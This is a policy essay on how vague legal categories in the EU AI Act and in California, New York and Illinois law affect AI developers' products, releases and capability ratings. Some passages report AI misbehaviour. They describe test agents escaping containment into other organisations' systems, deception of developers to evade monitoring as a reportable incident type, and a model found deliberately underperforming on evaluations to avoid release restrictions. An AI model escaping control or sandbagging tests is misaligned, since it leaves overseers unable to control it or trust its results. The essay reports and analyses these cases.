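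| California: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Sharp |
| California: "catastrophic risk" | Whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" | Unclear |
| California: "critical safety incident" | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Partly unclear |
| California: the developer's own framework | The developer's wording | As clear as the developer makes it |

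### What counts as an AI system

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* summarises the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, with some degree of autonomy. Anything built on a large language model clearly qualifies. The Commission's guidelines exclude "basic data processing" and "simple prediction systems", but Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that more advanced analytics software quickly falls into a grey area. A shop's forecasting tool is probably outside the Act if it predicts next week's sales from the average of the last four weeks, but its status is much less certain if it fits a statistical model to prices, weather and fifty other variables.

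A firm must also decide where one system ends and the next begins. A wider boundary brings more software under the duties to document, log and supervise. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat several connected AI systems as one, and assess "split architectures" as a whole so that firms cannot avoid the category by dividing a product into parts. But the law firm Slaughter and May points out that the draft still doesn't settle where a single system begins and ends.

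Researchers have trouble distinguishing a "model" from a "system", which carry different duties. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), adding a user interface to a model turns it into a system, and a demonstration on a university website may be enough.

The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use a system's output in the EU. For example, an American company's software could generate a picture that reaches a European reader through social media. Commission guidance suggests that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use should not by itself bring a company under the Act, but Slaughter and May warns that prohibiting EU use in the terms of service may not be enough to prove that the use was unauthorised. US publishers were similarly unsure whether they were "targeting" Europeans under the GDPR.

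### Banned and high-risk uses

The European Commission's guide to the AI Act lists nine banned practices. Some are fairly clear, such as collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. The ban on manipulation is much vaguer, because it depends on whether a technique "materially" distorts people's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Like the other bans, it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

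The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company that sells a "nudification" app for this purpose plainly violates the ban. A company with a general image generator violates it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse.

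A company whose filters stop 99.5% of abusive requests cannot tell from this text whether the remaining 0.5% is too much. Under the Calfee–Craswell model, we would expect some companies to also refuse lawful requests, such as those for medical drawings or virtual clothes-fitting, although the preamble mentions both as permissible.

A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. The draft guidelines narrow the list slightly by treating its headings as part of the test, so credit scoring is covered only if it affects access to essential services. A system can also be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself.

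The 2026 amendments rewrote the definition of a safety component because, according to the preamble, the old one was not clear enough for companies to classify their own systems. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count. For example, AI that a lift manufacturer uses only to shorten waiting times falls outside the category. But the same software is a safety component, regardless of how the manufacturer labels it, if a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

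The provider decides the intended purpose, as with medicines in the US, which could encourage providers to describe a system differently to avoid stricter rules. The failure test limits this, since a new description does not make a fault less dangerous. The amendments also move most duties for AI in machinery to the EU's Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers will have fewer overlapping rules to reconcile.

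### The exception for systems with a minor role

A system on the high-risk list escapes the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) of the Act recognises four cases:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
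- It performs a preparatory task.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. Sorting job applications by date is a procedural task, while ranking the applicants is profiling. Software that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify. Summarising looks like a preparatory task, but if the summary highlights "leadership potential" it evaluates the applicant, and the recruiter may never read the original.

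This resembles the test in New York City's hiring law, and here too the provider makes the judgment. But the EU requires more from a company that claims the exception. The company must document its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the requirement. Regulators can therefore find the companies that claimed an exception, which New York's regulator cannot do. They still can't find a company that decided its product was never on the list.

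Providers of high-risk systems also lack guidance on what they must do. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows official "harmonised" standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one such standard, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due in February 2026 and are still a draft.

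Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. That seems right about the list of uses and the minor-role exception, whose wording barely changed, but somewhat unfair to the new definition of a safety component.

The delay has also created another unclear line. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline may keep selling the same type without meeting the new rules until it makes a "significant" change to the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the product, even if an update would make it safer.

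### How many firms are unsure of their category

In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft EU AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

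In an earlier survey of 113 European AI start-ups, which appliedAI ran with several national AI associations, 33% expected their systems to count as high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15% for the whole market. Some start-ups may have been too cautious, but the survey may also have attracted firms worried about the law. AI start-ups are also more likely than the average firm to work in sensitive fields such as health.

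Both results are out of date in one respect, because legislators later added the minor-role exception in its present form. The exception takes some systems out of the category but gives firms another vague phrase to interpret, so it could have raised or lowered the 40% figure. Neither survey shows what firms did about their doubts. Slaughter and May reports that many organisations fear the "high-risk" label will put off customers. A firm with that worry has a reason to claim the exception even when compliance would cost it little.

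### General-purpose models and computing thresholds

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products. Because "wide range" is vague, the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A very narrow model above that threshold can still fall outside the category.

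Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category because of factors such as its test results, number of users or the quality of its training data. A developer can therefore calculate whether the presumption applies, but can't be sure that a model below the threshold will stay out of the category.

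The EU AI Act's computing threshold is clearer than a test based on danger would be, but it is only a proxy for danger. A developer can sometimes build a capable model with less counted computing, for example by training it on another model's answers. Slaughter and May also objects that a model built only to find software flaws, or only to design biological molecules, might be very dangerous, yet it cannot be a systemic-risk model under the Act because it isn't general-purpose.

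Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties for the modification, if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations.

Developers often don't disclose how much computing they used to train a model. A company that modifies a model without knowing this figure becomes a provider if its changes use more than one-third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, or one-third of 10^23 for any other. Suppose a systemic-risk model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A company that knows this can use up to 10^26 operations on its changes without becoming a provider, while a company that doesn't know has a limit of about 3.3 × 10^24, which is thirty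 times lower. The rule deals with missing information by setting a stricter limit for companies that lack it, though few companies use enough computing to reach even the lower limit when they adapt a model.

The Act has no comparable number for AI *systems*. A company takes over the provider's duties if it "substantially" modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Slaughter and May asks whether using a system for a new purpose, without altering the software, would be enough. An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on those duties without realising it.

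### Models that developers have not released

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and prototyping before release. These exclusions drew fairly little attention until the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems.

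The EU AI Act's exemption for pre-market research and testing does not cover testing in "real world conditions". According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes a contained test environment and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, which helps developers argue that they are still exempt. But if the exemption covers escapes, a company that plans a careful public trial has more duties under the Act than one whose containment fails.

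Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that models used only inside the company that developed them are generally outside the Act, as long as no product or service depends on them and they don't affect people's rights. Both conditions are open to dispute. A company's chatbot might depend on a model that writes much of its code, and a model that breaks into a database might affect the rights of the people whose records are there. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume their in-house models are out of scope, and notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's July incident.

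*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways of reading the Act's scope so that it covers internally deployed models and systems, then tests them against the exemptions for scientific research and for work before release. One difficulty for such readings is where a system is used. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use "in the Union", so the Act more easily covers a laboratory whose engineers use a model in Dublin than one whose staff all work in San Francisco.

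The Commission has a stronger case for applying the Act to pre-release tests if the developer later sells the model. Its guidelines treat the model's life as beginning with the main training run, and the duty to manage systemic risk covers that whole life, so the Act could cover those tests, at least once the model is on sale. This reading does not extend to a research model that the company never sells.

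Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, reports that the office sent both companies formal questions after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers such testing at all, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A decision, and probably a court case after it, would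 be the first authoritative answer to these questions.

### Frontier developers in three US states

California's SB 53 avoids this problem by attaching its duties to training instead of sale. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The developer must have used or intend to use that much computing itself, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model is not covered. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue, must also assess catastrophic risk from using its models internally, even if it never releases them, and send the state summaries, normally every three months.

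California's AI safety law counts a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass injury or billion-dollar damage as "catastrophic" only if it involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. They can do so after a disaster, but a developer has to apply the standard beforehand, using tests that may miss what the model can do.

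A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
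- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first and third kinds are fairly clear because they require an injury, but that requirement also excludes a great deal. If agents escaped and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, as in the July incident, the developer would probably have to report it only if it was of the fourth kind or the damage exceeded $1 billion. The fourth kind depends on the developer's own view of how much the risk has increased. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which lowers the cost of reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's sense, although a report could still prompt an investigation.

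Singer and colleagues write that California still has choices to make in putting the law into practice, including which companies to cover, how detailed those companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that aligned it more closely with California's SB 53, but *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds differences that may matter for compliance. The RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and its fines for violations after the first can reach $3 million each. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could issue rules that clarify the act's definitions without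 waiting for a lawsuit.

Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. The law requires companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction requires (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar earlier efforts (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). Companies must also report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there may be an imminent danger to life (Developments Today, *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*). An auditor gives a company a second opinion on how it reads the rules before a regulator or court becomes involved.

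### A legal line that the company writes

The states leave the most important line, which capabilities are too dangerous, to the developers. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine the developer for violating that framework. The law does not set those thresholds or prescribe which safeguards are enough. It is much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) observed.

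A developer that writes a precise safety rule takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague rule. Suppose two developers have identical models and safeguards. One promises to add a particular safeguard before releasing any model that scores above 60% on a named hacking test, while the other promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" hacking ability. If both release a model that scores 61% without the safeguard, the first has broken the law, and its published results prove it. To fine the second, the state would have to show what "appropriate" and "significant" meant.

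In the economic models, a regulator or court draws the line and the firm guesses where it is, but here the firm writes the line and can keep it unclear, leaving the state to guess. The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex was about unclear wording that OpenAI had written itself, so the company could explain what it had meant.

Developers also have reasons to make precise promises, which can reassure customers, employees and regulators. SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a rule becomes vaguer. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but vague statements are seldom false, and the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

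### Comparing the penalties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the EU's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Alphabet, the parent company of the AI developer Google, reported about $350 billion in revenue for 2024 in its annual report. The European maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be about $10.5 billion, or 10,500 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. The multiple is 300 for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and about 15 at California's $500 million revenue threshold. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a company that breaks its framework for several models, or over many days, might owe several million dollars. For 1,000 violations, Alphabet would owe at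 most $1 billion, less than a tenth of the European maximum.

The EU's AI Office can also fine a company for each day it refuses an inspection or ignores an order. This applies to products the office supervises, such as those made by the same company as the underlying model. The penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about $48 million a day for a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue. A lawyer told The Next Web that a developer can also be fined for refusing an information request, even if it has broken no other rule.

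These are maximum amounts, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate. It has not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. A company with Alphabet's revenue that saw a 1% chance of a fine one-tenth of the maximum would expect to lose $10.5 million, which is small beside the cost of training a leading model. Under the theory of unclear lines, the European penalties are large enough to cause over-compliance and reframing if companies believe the Commission will use them. California's penalties are closer to the light fines that tend to lead firms to gamble, unless the firms fear a lawsuit or the publicity more than the fine.

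## What developers build and where they release it

If companies take the European fines seriously, some are probably redesigning, rewording, delaying or dropping products because they cannot tell which legal category those products fall into. Several recent decisions appear to fit this pattern. But companies rarely explain their decisions fully, and the reasons they give in public may also help their lobbying.

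### Possible ways around the AI Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian describe how a company could obey the wording of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. They group the methods by whether the company avoids the Act's scope, uses one of its exemptions or moves into a more lightly regulated category. They cite estimates that complying may cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and openly breaking the Act risks a heavy fine, so companies have a reason to look for lawful ways around it.

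A company could try to avoid the Act's scope by adding a nominal human reviewer and arguing that software which only advises an employee lacks the autonomy of an AI system. If the argument succeeded, the company would escape the Act's rules on human oversight, even though people tend to rely too heavily on such advice. But the argument looks weak because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations.

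A company could organise commercial work as research to use the Act's exemption for scientific research, which does not clearly exclude research by businesses. Data or models from the exempt project might later end up in products.

The maker of an AI tutor could seek a lighter regulatory category by presenting the tutor as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. General-purpose models carry fewer duties than systems intended for scoring exams, which are high-risk.

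The three researchers found few documented cases of these kinds of conduct and argue largely from precedent. After the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but were not covered by the rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules. These precedents make it plausible that AI companies will reframe their products, but they don't show that unclear wording is the cause, since Chrysler could measure its car against the rule.

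Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not take a system with a listed high-risk purpose out of the category merely by requiring a person to be involved. The person's role would matter only as evidence that the software does a minor task, such as preparing files for someone else's assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

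### Late launches in Europe

Evidence about release dates is much better. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rate was the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers found 68 cases across the EU and UK and tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause of 56. They attributed nine others mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They had to rely on public sources, which tend to repeat the companies' own accounts.

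Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially to training models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the data end before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

The most useful finding is the difference between the EU and the UK, because their data protection laws are broadly similar. If companies were avoiding a fixed cost of compliance, they would probably have skipped the smaller British market more often, but they skipped it less. GovAI attributes the gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. British regulators, for example, fairly quickly allowed Meta to rely on legitimate interest to train on its users' public posts. EU regulators took months to agree on an opinion, which national authorities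 then had to interpret. The comparison fits the claim that unclear rules and credible penalties together make firms over-comply, but it cannot separate their effects. The EU's many languages may also explain some of the gap.

Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found no delayed public release in Europe in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests companies' compliance teams have matured and regulators have made the law clearer. Raskolnikov would predict the same trend, since caution about a vague standard tends to fade.

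Individual launches reveal more about motives.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Apple withheld it in June 2024 and brought it to iPhones in spring 2025 | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act | Possible over-compliance |
| Llama 3.2 models that read images | From September 2024, Meta's licence gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation | Probable over-compliance |
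| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | OpenAI released it in October 2024, weeks after the US launch | The AI Act, according to press reports | Over-compliance, if the reports are right |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | OpenAI left out the EU and UK in December 2024 and added them in February 2025 | Legal uncertainty, according to an analyst | Neither, on this evidence |
| Siri AI | Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads in June 2026, with no release date | The Commission's reading of the Digital Markets Act | Neither |

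The voice feature is the clearest case of a developer being cautious about a rule that its product probably did not break. Press reports linked the delay to the AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions, but Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, notes that the ban covers only workplaces and schools. The ban also did not apply until February 2025. OpenAI may have worried that customers would use the feature at work, or it may have needed the extra weeks for reasons unrelated to the ban.

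Meta withheld its image-reading models from the EU but released text-only models there, and its licence let Europeans use other companies' products that contained the image-reading models. Meta gave the models away, so it had little direct revenue to offset even a small chance of a GDPR fine, which makes over-compliance likely. But Meta was also campaigning for looser European rules at the time, and withholding a popular model put pressure on lawmakers.

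On Sora, Fortune (2025) quotes an analyst who blames late European launches on "an inordinate amount of uncertainty." The AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not apply in the UK. Generating video also takes a lot of computing power, which is a good reason to launch in stages.

Apple's two delays concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. The Pelican Institute's *The European Union Bet on Regulation and Lost*, a critique of EU policy, reports that Apple cited the law's "regulatory uncertainties" in 2024. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Apple and the European Commission mostly disagreed about what Apple should do. Apple said that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access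 to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the law prevented the launch.

The DMA seems to have caused the Siri delay, since Apple held the product back on the devices the law covers. But by 2026 the Commission had said plainly that rivals must have an equal chance from the start. Apple was refusing a duty it disliked, perhaps partly to protect its own assistant from competition, and a clearer rule would not have changed that.

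### Caution about the AI Act

Oliver Howley, a partner at the law firm Proskauer, told TechRepublic in 2025 that some companies were delaying or limiting European launches because "the compliance path isn't clear" under the AI Act and a mistake would cost too much. He named no companies. GovAI studied only four large developers, so smaller firms could be holding back without appearing in its data. Large developers have lawyers who expect vagueness, such as Anthropic's Ronan Davy, who told a 2025 conference that "there is going to be ambiguity, and that's OK", according to IAPP (2025).

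In a trade group's survey of small technology companies, nearly 60% of European respondents and 44% of American ones said regulation had delayed their product development, according to Jones (2025), *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Most of the European figure may therefore reflect the ordinary delays that come with regulation. Consumer and civil society groups respond to such complaints by arguing that safety should come first. They have a point if a delay gives a company time to fix a real problem, since that kind of delay is ordinary compliance.

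*Studying AI Act Mentions* reports that Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited the Act when it announced on Hugging Face that it had deprecated Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. The company wanted to "clean up and consolidate" its range and "get ahead of" the Act's requirements. Both models were several years old and newer versions had replaced them, so the company gave up little. If the Act influenced the decision at all, the work of documenting old models explains it better than doubt about their category, so I would not count this as evidence that unclear categories changed what the company built or disclosed.

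Unclear scope may also lead a company to change a product everywhere. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, and Anthropic responded by watermarking Claude's text worldwide. The watermark slightly affects Claude's wording, which angered some users. Slaughter and May reports that Anthropic linked the change to the Act, but suggests that a separate European version might have taken too much computing power. Marking everything also removes any doubt about which texts fall under the Act because they end up in the EU. Whether doubt or computing power was the main reason, Anthropic is doing more than the Act requires outside Europe.

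### Purposes that the terms of use exclude

Providers describe the intended purpose of their own systems, so a company that sells a general chatbot can try to keep it out of the high-risk category by forbidding customers to rank job applicants with it, even though the chatbot could still rank them just as well.

The European Commission tries to limit this tactic in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Banning a use in the terms of use is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper interprets this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed AI tools are high-risk.

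Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot. One bans recruitment in its terms but advertises to personnel departments, so its product is high-risk under the draft. The other sells it as a writing assistant and excludes recruitment in every document, so its product is not high-risk. An employer could use either one to rank applicants, and with the writing assistant the provider's duties may pass to the employer. The classification therefore depends on whether the provider excludes recruitment consistently, even when the software has the same abilities.

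*Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), from the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. A provider that follows this advice and does nothing else changes only how it describes its product. If it also blocks requests for high-risk uses or closes the accounts of customers who make them, it is genuinely excluding those uses, and fewer people will face an untested system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether authorities may judge an AI agent by how customers actually use it rather than by the provider's stated purpose.

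Developers' published terms do not always exclude high-risk uses. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and education without human review. An employer may still use the software to rank applicants if a person checks the result, and under the Commission's draft the system would remain high-risk despite the review. The policy looks like a safety rule rather than reframing, because it applies worldwide and a careful reviewer can prevent harm.

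Smaller developers rarely mention the Act. Among more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, *Studying AI Act Mentions* found 1,394 that refer to it. Of these, 1,129 contain a short statement about compliance or responsibility, and some of the statements pass the responsibility to users. Only nine claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. The silence of the other developers is as hard to interpret as that of New York's employers.

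### Health and therapy chatbots

Makers of health chatbots have even more to gain from careful wording. In the EU, software meant to suggest diagnoses from patients' data can fall under both medical-device law and the AI Act (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). In the US, the FDA considers a product's intended use, as it does with wellness wearables. A company that offers "information" or "support" has a better chance of staying outside these categories than one that offers a diagnosis.

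In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and fitness apps to its chatbot. OpenAI said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users will still ask what a test result means, so the disclaimer does not remove the risk of a wrong answer. The disclaimer is also sensible safety advice that a careful company would give under any law. I would classify it as possible reframing. A record of how OpenAI chose the wording would be stronger evidence, but none is public.

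OpenAI did not initially offer ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. This is consistent with GovAI's finding of no delayed model releases in early 2026, because the study counts models and ChatGPT Health is a feature. Strict European rules on health data and medical software are a likely reason, but outsiders cannot rule out an ordinary staged launch.

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada and Utah also passed laws on AI and mental health that year. In September the Associated Press reported that some companies had blocked users in Illinois, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. Earkick, which had described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor", now called it a "chatbot for self care".

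Earkick's change is the best-documented reframing in this group. It counts as reframing because the new description does not make the chatbot's replies any safer. Blocking users in Illinois is harder to classify, since it is ordinary compliance for an app that promises therapy but over-compliance for one that only offers a sympathetic conversation. The companies that waited were gambling, as the theory predicts when a firm considers the expected fine small. The Illinois law did not change how much these companies earned from users elsewhere, so the three responses differed because firms judged the law's reach and their own risk differently.

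In November 2025, the FDA asked outside advisers how it should treat mental-health devices that use generative AI, which composes its own replies. It had not yet authorised any. Woebot, an early mental-health chatbot, had closed its app that June. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of obtaining FDA authorisation, according to the health news site STAT, and said that AI was moving faster than the regulators. Even under clear rules, cost alone could have ended the product. But the lack of a settled route to authorisation for newer language models probably made it harder for the company to replace its old technology. Unclear evidence requirements similarly slowed first-of-a-kind medical devices.

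### Removing a dangerous ability

A developer can also reduce what a model is able to do. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The model therefore failed about twice as many of the test's tasks as it otherwise would have.

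Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse and did not attribute the decision to any law. That explanation is credible because the company planned to publish the model's weights, which it did in November, and a developer cannot recall published weights or monitor everyone who uses them. The legal benefit would also have been small. The EU and California define their main categories of powerful models by training compute, which hardly changes when a developer leaves out one subject, and neither sets a maximum score on a hacking test.

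The removal is a real but limited reduction in risk, not over-compliance or reframing. People with suitable data may be able to train some of the missing skill back into the model.

Other developers leave the dangerous ability in the model and restrict who can use it. GovAI lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the models released only to selected organisations in early 2026. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos, along with its widely available model Fable. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now restrict Europeans' access to the best models more than European regulation does.

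## How developers rate and report dangerous capabilities

Before a developer can restrict or report a dangerous capability, someone at the company has to decide that the model has it. California, New York and Illinois let each developer set the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. The same company sets that level, runs the tests, and pays for the safeguards that a high rating requires.

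### From test scores to a rating

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model in the first dispute under California's law, describes the rating process in unusual detail. OpenAI staff studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways into a system, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. They then chose a test for each skill and set a passing mark.

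- In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a professional-level set, GPT-5.3-Codex did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- In CVE-Bench, it has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. It succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor.
- In Cyber Range, it attacks simulated networks in several steps. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight.

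These three tests are proxies, because OpenAI's threshold for a "High" rating concerns attacks on real organisations, which nobody can safely test. OpenAI requires a model to pass all three for the rating, but does not consider passing them proof that the model could carry out such attacks. Earlier models had failed at least one.

How a company scores a test can matter as much as the test itself. In Cyber Range, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted the scenario as passed if any attempt succeeded. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would have an 81% chance of passing. If each attempt counted separately, as in CVE-Bench, the same model would score 10%. Both methods are reasonable, since an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while one who sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt.

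A low score can understate what a model is able to do. Models sometimes refuse dangerous tasks that they could do, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some models also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deceptive behaviour and found that it sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to biology or chemistry questions. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release.

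Test results then go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and to the company's leaders, who weigh them with other evidence. For GPT-5.3-Codex that evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model scored 86% on simulated network attacks, up from its predecessor's 68%, and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, down from 75%. The model solved none of a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks.

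### "Cannot rule out" and "not shown"

When evidence about a dangerous capability is mixed, a developer can apply the higher rating unless it can rule the capability out, or it can wait until someone has shown that the model has the capability.

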